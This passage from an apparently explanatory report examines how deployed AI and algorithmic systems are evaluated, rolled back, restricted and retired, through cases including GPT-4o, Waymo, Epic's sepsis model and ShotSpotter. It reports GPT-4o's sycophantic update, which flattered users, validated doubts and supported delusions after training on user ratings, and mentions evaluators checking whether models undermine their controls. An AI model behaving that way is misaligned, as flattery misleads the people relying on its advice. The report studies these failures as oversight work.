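The pilots are short and limited in scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, tests and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, which helps readers judge a favourable report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

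OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot was much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

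Altman's promise followed a similar one from Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

These arrangements mainly concern how companies train and test models. An insurer that buys a chatbot built on one of the models may learn about a general weakness from a published report, but it won't learn from that report whether its own chatbot gave a customer the wrong deadline.

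### Reporting incidents to the public and to US states

OpenAI also has a process for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. Most incidents so far have come from training. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag a case. The company aims to publish it within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, while complex cases take longer. Staff who think a case should be disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled, though those executives have the most to lose from bad publicity.

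*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes two state laws that set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. Neither deadline applies to a company that only uses such a model, so the insurer would have to set its own.

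## Four decisions compared

Companies and governments have had to make these decisions, usually with incomplete records. OpenAI rolled back a chatbot update, California restricted Waymo's driverless cars, the software company Epic rebuilt a medical model, and Chicago retired its gunshot detectors. The four decisions differ widely in how long they took and how well later evidence supports them.

### Rollback: OpenAI's GPT-4o update

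OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too easily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published a week later, the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

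Before the release, the model had generally done well on OpenAI's prepared questions. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. They said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' unease.

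Approval ratings are a poor way to detect flattery because people usually rate an answer before they find out whether it was good advice. Suppose 1,000 users ask whether their business plan will work, and 700 of the plans are bad. If 90% of people approve of good news and 50% approve of bad news, a model that tells everyone the truth gets 270 + 350 = 620 approvals. A model that praises every plan gets 900, and the extra 280 all come from the 700 users it misled.

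When training the update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, which push a model towards answers that score well. OpenAI then used the same kind of rating to judge the result in the A/B test, so the test wasn't an independent check. A better test would have given the model plans with known flaws and counted how often it praised them.

After the release, many users complained. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act within four days because rolling back to an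 earlier version didn't require it to diagnose the fault first. Anthropic, by contrast, took weeks to trace the faults in Claude Code. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even four days exposed many people to the fault.

The diagnosis came later and is tentative. OpenAI thinks several changes, including the new use of ratings, each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that soon turns out badly, but less with flattery that can keep users satisfied for years.

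The changes to the release process seem more useful. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. Giving testers more power will sometimes delay a good update, but that matters little for a model that had received five major updates in about a year.

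### Restriction: Waymo on freeways

Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in 15 metropolitan areas. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

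Within about a week of the order, Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply. If the cars run similar software everywhere, the fault probably affects them in other states too. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

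Fortune also reports Waymo's best evidence of safety, the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on the baseline, meaning which human drivers count as comparable. But even if the figure is exactly right, the DMV could also be right about construction zones, for three reasons.

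First, as with the chatbot's errors on flood questions, a rare fault hardly changes an average. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, Waymo's figure would be 82% lower. Another 20 crashes in construction zones would still leave it 80% lower, but those 20 would matter far more to road crews than the average would.

Second, the figure counts only crashes with injuries. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected the figure. They are near misses, and a few near misses without an injury prove little about the risk. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, even after ten of them, the chance of an injury each time could still be as high as 26%.

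Third, the analysis ended in June, so it can't reflect anything that happened later.

The same figures help explain why the response was partial. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, so the human rate is about 5.6 times Waymo's. Taking the cars off city streets as well would move many passengers to human drivers and probably cause more injuries, without making freeway construction zones any safer.

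Banning the cars only from construction zones would have kept more of the service, but it might not have worked, because the cars had evidently failed to recognise or respect some closures. The wider ban was easier to apply because freeways are easy to mark on a map. But Waymo's cars may be safer than human drivers on freeways too, despite this fault, in which case the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Checking this would require injury rates for freeways alone, and serious crashes in construction zones are too rare for their rate to be measured quickly.

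The California DMV's ban on Waymo robotaxis using freeways stays until Waymo proves that it has fixed the safety problems, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). This demand is reasonable because Waymo had already paused freeway rides once in 2026 over safety issues and then resumed them. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A US vehicle recall requires the maker to remedy a safety defect, often with a software update, but doesn't by itself take the cars off the road.

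### Modification: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured the surge across four health systems, Michigan's among them:

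| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. But sending healthier people home can't increase the number of alerts, which rose by 43%, so the new patients must have set off many of them. The study didn't check whether the alerts were correct, so they may have correctly identified gravely ill patients. Even correct alerts can be useless, though, if staff already know how ill the patients are or if the hospital's routine for sepsis doesn't suit COVID-19. The nurses' reports were therefore a good reason to pause the alerts, but they didn't show whether the model had become less accurate.

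In fact the model had done poorly at Michigan even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, examined 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients, and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert:

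- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).
- About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.
- The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The last figure is probably the most important for a hospital, because an alert does little good if doctors are already treating the patient.

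The study also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Michigan's figure was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. (Some press reports wrote that the model was right 63% of the time, but the AUC doesn't measure that.)

Both figures can be correct because Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Epic's definition counted it as a success when the model flagged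 sepsis that doctors already suspected. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input.

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, so the study can't have prompted Epic to start. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and that hospitals had always been able to tailor the first model. The new version came out in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records.

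The second version performed clearly better in newer evaluations. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC rose from 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis rose from 7–14% to 13–26%.

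Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The right threshold also varies between hospitals. A score of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, but the equivalent score at Emory Healthcare in Georgia was 37. Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold.

The alerts may also have influenced the outcomes used to judge them, because clinicians who saw an alert may have ordered the antibiotics and cultures that are part of the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the model silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model's AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, within the range of the other study, which suggests that the alerts had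 not badly distorted that study's results.

In the silent test, the AUC varied from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis. At one threshold the model caught 82% of cases, but only 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no drift over almost six months.

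In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the better second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, so their hospitals did not benefit from the improvement. Neither 2026 study measured whether the new version saves lives, which is its main purpose.

### Retirement: ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a system for detecting gunfire with microphones placed around a city. An algorithm flags loud noises that resemble gunshots and calculates where they came from, then a company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago became the company's largest customer in 2018, when it signed a three-year, $33 million contract.

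The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counts 50,176 alerts to which police responded from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. They linked a documented stop of a person to 2.1% of all the alerts.

These figures don't measure the error rate, because someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive. About one alert in six (8,346) also had no recorded outcome. Even if all of those had led to evidence of a gun crime, the share of alerts that did so would have been only 26%.

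SoundThinking (then called ShotSpotter) argued in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general had audited how the police used the tool, not how well it worked, and had relied on incomplete data. The first objection is partly right, because a detector can correctly report a shot that leads to no evidence. The inspector general also acknowledged the gaps in the data and made no recommendation. But poor records are hardly a reason to renew a contract, and the inspector general criticised the police for keeping records that obstructed an analysis of the tool's effectiveness, according to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*.

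Evidence from other places is mixed. The inspector general cites a study that found only 12.4% of shootings in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call about gunfire, so the microphones could alert police to many shootings that residents don't report. Another study found that police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80% in St. Louis, with no significant fall in crime. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

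Eight months before the report came out, the city had extended its ShotSpotter contract to August 2023 without first counting the results. It stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024, about three years after the report.

### New York's opposite decision

New York's police department had similar figures and chose to continue. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that police confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts in the months it sampled. In June 2023 there were 940 alerts. Police confirmed 122 as shootings, attributed 47 to something else, such as firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771. Officers spent about 427 hours on the 818 alerts without a confirmed shooting, or twice that if they worked in pairs.

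By the contract's own measure, the system was doing very well. The target was 90%, and the formula was:

alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

False alarms count as alerts, so they raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, which gives a score of 105/135, or 78%. If the company had sent another 165 alerts about fireworks, the score would have risen to 270/300, or 90%, even though the company had detected no more shootings. The audit doesn't accuse the company of doing this. But a contract with such a formula penalises the company for missed shootings and not for false alarms, which the police have to deal with.

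The police rejected confirmed shootings as a measure because evidence may turn up after the first visit, but they didn't track whether it did. They also argued that alerts bring officers to victims sooner. The auditors found that officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after an emergency call about outdoor gunfire, while published figures had suggested a difference of about five minutes. The police replied that a caller may hesitate for minutes before phoning, which is plausible and would make the real advantage larger than the auditors measured.

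The auditors recommended a thorough evaluation before any renewal. The police answered that there wasn't time for one and that ending the service "may endanger the public", although the contract had about six months left. They then signed a renewal to December 2027. In February 2025 the comptroller declined to register it only for procedural reasons, such as an extra one-year option that city rules did not allow. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) states that the audit played no part in that decision.

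### How similar records can support both decisions

A short calculation shows how much depends on values. Let b be the benefit of an alert that leads police to a confirmed shooting or gun crime, and c the cost of one that doesn't, including officers' time and the effect on residents. Leaving aside the company's fee, the system is worthwhile if b/c is greater than the number of fruitless alerts for each useful one:

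- In New York in June 2023, this was 818/122, or 6.7.
- In Chicago, among alerts with a recorded outcome, it was 37,274/4,556, or 8.2.

The two cities define success differently (New York accepts an emergency call as confirmation), so the small gap between their figures means little. Someone who would accept up to 20 fruitless visits to reach one more shooting would keep the system in both cities, while someone who would accept only 5 would end it in both.

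The New York police gave great weight to reaching victims quickly and to officers' safety, and treated visits that found nothing as part of the patrol. Their critics gave more weight to residents of areas with many alerts. Chicago's inspector general had found evidence that frequent alerts changed how some officers perceived and dealt with people in such areas. Better records could narrow the dispute, for instance by showing how many victims police reached only because of an alert, but they can't determine how many unnecessary police visits a neighbourhood should accept.

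Who makes the decision also matters. The police in both cities wanted to keep the system, and Chicago's police had asked for the extension in 2020. New York's police department negotiated the renewal itself, but Chicago's political leaders ended the service there.

Chicago has since partly reversed its decision. In November 2026 its voters overwhelmingly backed a referendum on resuming gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The vote is evidence of public support, but not that the technology works. In December, Phoenix renewed its own $6 million contract despite limited data on effectiveness (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews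 $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

### The cases side by side

OpenAI could act fastest because it had a previous version ready and controlled the whole system. Chicago first had to let a contract run out and settle a political dispute.

| | GPT-4o | Waymo | Epic sepsis model | ShotSpotter in Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the records showed | Good test results and approving users | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | An AUC of 0.76–0.83 by Epic's definition; a surge in alerts in 2020 | Evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of alerts |
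| What they missed | Flattery | Near misses in construction zones | Sepsis that clinicians had not yet recognised | Shots that left no evidence, and the outcome of one alert in six |
| Who gave warning | Some expert testers, then users | The DMV; a video showed the incident with the police | Nurses, about the number of alerts; researchers, about accuracy | The inspector general |
| Time to decide | Four days from first release to rollback | Nationwide pause within about a week of the DMV's order | Three to four weeks to pause alerts at Michigan; four years between versions | About three years from the report to the shutdown |
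| Decision | Return to the previous version | Keep city streets, stop freeways | Pause at one hospital; a new model from the developer | End the service |
| What came later | A tentative diagnosis, and new rules for releases | Two recalls, one still without a fix | Better accuracy, many false alarms, no evidence yet on survival | A vote to bring gunshot detection back |

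## Shutting a system down and what remains

An organisation that retires a system has to avoid breaking whatever relies on it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied campaigns against 40 algorithms, 24 of which had already fallen out of use. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms built into a larger process. When US courts ruled against algorithms that set people's care benefits, officials had to quickly find another way to do the assessments.

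### The procedure in order

Suppose the insurer retires its fraud model, which scores about 1,000 claims a week, and goes back to simple rules and staff:

1. Find everything that depends on the model. Engineers sort the past 13 months of log entries by the access key each caller used, and compare the result with the official list of users.
2. Prepare and test the fallback. Staff handle 200 past claims from the logs without seeing the model's scores, and a supervisor compares their decisions with the known outcomes. The logs also show how many claims came in during the busiest week, which the staff must be able to handle.
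3. Notify the people who use the model and those it affects. The logs identify the callers and the customers whose claims are still open.
4. Reduce the traffic in stages, for example to 50% and then 10%. At each stage, compare errors and delays between the claims that still go to the model and those that don't.
5. Revoke credentials and permissions. These include the keys that other programs use to call the model and the accounts the model uses to reach other systems. An agent may have opened some accounts itself, and its logs are the best place to find them.
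6. Archive the logs, the documentation and the complete version that was running. Rerun ten old claims from the archive. If the scores differ from the logged ones, something is probably missing.
7. Confirm that nothing still calls the model. Engineers leave the old address in place, where a small program refuses every request and logs who sent it.

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, also includes most of these steps and recommends planning them before building the system. It also recommends stopping the system's data feeds, which otherwise keep running for no purpose.

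The first step might produce a list like this:

| Caller | Requests in 13 months | Latest request | On the official list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims software | 56,000 | Today | Yes |
| Finance department's nightly report | 395 | Last night | Yes |
| A broker's website | 2,300 | Three days ago | No |
| Unknown key | 1 | Ten months ago | No |

The unknown key turns out to belong to the yearly pricing review. If the insurer had kept only six months of logs, it would not have learned about this caller until the next review failed.

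The model's logs can't identify people who rely on the model without calling it, such as an analyst who copies its fraud scores from the claims database. The database's access records may identify them. Another way to find such users is to switch the model off for an hour on a working day, with engineers ready to restore it, and see who complains.

A program that stops receiving scores may keep running without an error. For example, the broker's website might treat a missing score as 0, which to this model means no sign of fraud, and approve every claim. When the log of refused requests shows that a program is still requesting scores, engineers therefore need to check what it does without them. They should keep the refusals in place for at least 13 months, which takes few resources, to catch jobs that run once a year.

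An operator that rents its model can archive only the model's name and version, not the model, so it depends on the developer for any later test. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but this doesn't guarantee customers access to them.

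### What Australia asks of its agencies

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) is a public example of such a procedure. It applies to agencies that adopt it, whether they build a system or buy one. Each criterion is either required or recommended, and all seven for decommissioning are required. The explanatory notes under them are guidance unless otherwise specified.

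| Criterion | Agencies must | The notes add |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | Define the scope of the shutdown | Name the components to shut down or reuse, and the reason |
| 143 | Analyse the impact | Look for dependencies, risks and alternatives that keep the service going |
| 144 | Communicate the retirement proactively | Tell staff, partners and users when and why; consider a review of the system's whole life |
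| 145 | Keep compliance records | Include records of the retirement itself |
| 146 | Disable the system's dedicated computing resources | |
| 147 | Securely decommission or repurpose those resources | Wipe servers and storage, and end cloud services so that no data remains |
| 148 | Complete the documentation | Record lessons learnt, and send a final report to those concerned |

An agency can therefore meet the standard without reviewing how well the system worked. The note on criterion 145 is stricter than most, because it says agencies "must" preserve the records. None of the seven criteria mentions reducing traffic in stages, revoking access keys or watching for remaining callers, so an agency could follow all of them and still miss the broker's website. The criteria also don't require anyone to revisit decisions the system made.

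Criteria 145 and 147 can conflict if an agency carries them out in the wrong order, because wiping a server also wipes any logs on it. The risk of losing logs is greater with agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, an addendum on agents, tells agencies to ensure that each agent's tools, logs and resources are "properly removed or repurposed". The duty to keep records still applies, so the agency should copy the logs to an archive and check the copy before it removes anything.

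### Deleting personal data while keeping evidence

EU data protection law lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it, and retiring a system usually ends the purpose they collected it for. But a customer may appeal against a decision months later, and an auditor or a court may ask how the system made it. The law allows for this by letting organisations keep data they need for legal claims.

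The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market or into service. A developer that launches a hiring system in 2028 and retires it in 2031 must keep the documentation until 2038. The minimum for logs is only six months, so the organisation has to decide how much longer it needs them.

The insurer could base this decision on the time limit for complaints. If customers have three years to sue over a refused claim, it could keep the full records of refused claims slightly longer and delete those of paid claims sooner. However, a customer who says that the model treated older people worse can prove it only by comparing older customers' claims with those of others. The insurer should also keep a reduced record of every claim, with the age group, score and outcome but no name or claim number. Even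 this may identify someone in a very small group.

Deleting data from every backup is difficult. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* suggests cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted data so that nobody can read it. If the insurer encrypts each customer's log entries with a separate key, it can erase one customer's data from every copy at once. The fingerprints used to detect tampering with the logs will still match after the key is destroyed if the insurer computes them from the encrypted text.

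The archived model needs the same care, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. The chapter recommends treating the model file like raw personal data unless someone has checked that nobody can extract such data from it. Before deleting anything, the insurer should check for open customer requests and court orders that forbid deletion.

### When the algorithm goes but its effects stay

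Shutting a system down leaves its past decisions in force. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) examined an unusually clear case, the A-level grades of 2020. A-levels are British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries. When the pandemic forced exam boards to cancel the exams, the boards asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject without ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, partly based on each school's past results.

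The results of 11 August led to protests around the world. Six days later, the exam board that Ehsan and colleagues studied withdrew the adjusted grades and promised that no student would get less than the teacher's estimate. This seemed to undo the algorithm's effect. The researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, most of them twice. All 33 students' grades had risen or stayed the same.

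But the boards had banned ties because the algorithm needed a strict ranking, and all the teachers said they would have graded differently if they hadn't had to rank students. Nobody asked them to grade again, so the final results still contained an effect of the algorithm, which Ehsan and colleagues call its imprint.

This is good evidence that the effect existed, but not of its size. The interviews began almost a year after the events, and nobody compared grades given with and without a ranking. If schools had kept the first estimates teachers made before the ranking, the boards could have made that comparison and perhaps used those estimates.

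Most organisations do less than the exam boards did. In most cases where the owner had used an algorithm before abandoning it, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the owner had reconsidered past decisions. Employers did not screen rejected résumés again, for example. The study relied on public sources, so it may have missed some corrections that were not publicised. Compensation was also rare. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged for benefits fraud, but Frimpong (2026) notes in *AI Debris* that by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

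### Reviewing past decisions from the logs

Suppose an employer retires a screening model that rejected 5,000 applicants in its last year. Reading all the applications again would take too long, but the employer can use the logs to narrow the search:

1. Staff list the rejected applicants, with the inputs, the score, the version and any change a person made to the result.
2. They reread a random 200 applications without seeing the scores, which could influence them, and find 10 people who should have had an interview. That is 5%, or about 250 of the 5,000 (probably between 120 and 450).
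3. They look for what the 10 have in common. Eight had taken a career break, which the model treated as a lack of experience.
4. They search the logged inputs for career breaks, find 400 rejected applicants and reread all of those applications. At the rate in the sample, about 200 of the 400 were wrongly rejected.
5. They reread another random sample from the remaining 4,600 to look for other faults.
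6. They write to the people affected, offer them a new chance to apply and correct their records.

Running a corrected model on the logged inputs would be faster, but it would repeat any fault it shares with the original model. Even a careful review can't give back a job that someone else now holds. The review also has to happen before the employer deletes the logs, so the employer should decide whether to hold one before setting the deletion date.

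Frimpong proposes a shutdown protocol that includes preserving the decision logs, keeping an appeals channel open and naming an officer responsible for the remaining harm. Frimpong doubts that many organisations would follow it voluntarily, because they would be producing evidence against themselves. Regulators or large customers would probably have to require it and give some protection to organisations that report their failures honestly.

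### What other systems and staff have learned

A retired system's outputs can remain in an organisation's records, where people take them as facts and newer models are trained on them. If the insurer's database lists a customer as "suspected fraud" because of a score from the old model, the next fraud model may learn from that label. The insurer can prevent this by storing the source of every label and leaving the old model's labels out of the training data. If it hasn't stored the sources, it can find those labels by matching claim numbers against the old model's logs.

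The technology may also continue elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues trace the history of PredPol, a predictive policing company that renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its system. In 2023 SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property.

Staff may also have forgotten how to do the work themselves. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a firm where the loss of skill became apparent only when it stopped using software that had automated its fixed-asset accounting. According to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024), the accountants struggled to do the tasks by hand, which significantly disrupted work for clients. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), also by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, warns that neither workers nor managers may notice such a loss while the automation is running. One case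 can't show how common the problem is, but it is a good reason to test the fallback on real claims instead of asking staff whether they could cope. An operator can also have staff handle a few cases a week without the system for as long as it runs, which keeps them in practice and gives an up-to-date baseline for their error rate.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. In 2025, it had rolled back an update that made the same model flatter users. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

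OpenAI had already tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had called it a companion or a substitute for a therapist (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). One wrote, "I lost my digital friend" (quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026). Before the second removal, some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). The campaign to save the model was still active in October 2026, when one supporter asked OpenAI to publish its weights (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026, a Chinese news report).

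A share of 0.1% is good evidence that most users would hardly notice the removal. It is much weaker evidence about how many people depended on the model, or how strongly:

- A small share of a very large number is still many people. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts it at roughly 800,000 a day.
- Only paying subscribers had got the model back. If 0.1% refers to all users and, say, one user in 20 pays, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day.
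- A daily figure doesn't show whether the same people come back. If everyone who used GPT-4o did so once a week, seven times as many people would have used it in a week as on an average day.
- Someone who tries the model once counts as much as someone who talks to it for three hours every night.

OpenAI could have learned more from its logs by counting the people who had used GPT-4o on most days for several months and checking how many of them had tried a newer model and gone back. But these figures would measure habit rather than need, since a daily user might switch easily and an occasional user might have no good substitute. The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a better test of dependence because it showed how people reacted when they lost the model.

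Protests don't measure dependence well either, because a few committed people can write a large share of the posts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. The largest group (30%) concerned users' experiences with the model and their trust in the company, and another concerned how OpenAI had managed the change, including the notice period and whether the replacements were ready. Strong attachment is also not necessarily a reason to keep a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers it a safety concern when a model's emotional appeal leads users to oppose its retirement. But people who rely on a model for emotional support probably need more than 15 days to prepare for losing it.

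The 0.1% also left out everyone who used GPT-4o through other companies' products, which could still reach it through OpenAI's API. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends on 14 January 2027 and that OpenAI is withdrawing the smaller GPT-4o mini on the same day. It warns website owners that a plugin on their site may run on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI can see which accounts still call these models, but a website's owner may have to ask the plugin's maker which model it uses.

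## What the records cannot settle about responsibility

When a customer loses a claim because an insurer's chatbot gave the wrong deadline, the question of who is responsible can stay open long after the insurer has repaired or retired the chatbot. People can agree that the developer's new version misread the date 04/03, that the insurer had left its dates ambiguous and that a supervisor did nothing about Monday's first complaint, and still disagree about who is responsible. They disagree partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

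### Four meanings of "responsible"

| Meaning | Question | In the insurer's case | What a log contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | What led to the harm? | The new version and the ambiguous dates together | A lot: the order of events, and the material for rerunning them |
| Duty | Who was supposed to prevent it? | Perhaps the supervisor, perhaps the developer's testers | Little, unless someone recorded who had which task |
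| Blame | Who deserves criticism or punishment? | The supervisor, if it was unreasonable to ignore the complaint | Some of the facts, such as who opened which warning and when |
| Compensation | Who has to pay? | Probably the insurer, which may then reclaim the money from the developer | Evidence of the harm and its cause; law and contracts determine the rest |

The answers can point to different parties. The insurer may owe the customer money even if all its staff behaved sensibly. If every customer had happened to check the deadline elsewhere, nobody would have lost a claim and the insurer would owe nothing, but the supervisor would have been just as careless.

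Rerunning a failed task can help establish why it failed, but rerunning the chatbot cannot show whether a supervisor should have acted on a single complaint.

### From "did not intervene" to "is to blame"

Many AI systems have a person who is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. If the log contains a warning, then harm, and no override in between, it is tempting to conclude that this person is to blame. The conclusion requires at least five further premises:

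1. **Duty.** Intervening was this person's job at that moment. The supervisor may have had to read complaints only for a monthly report.
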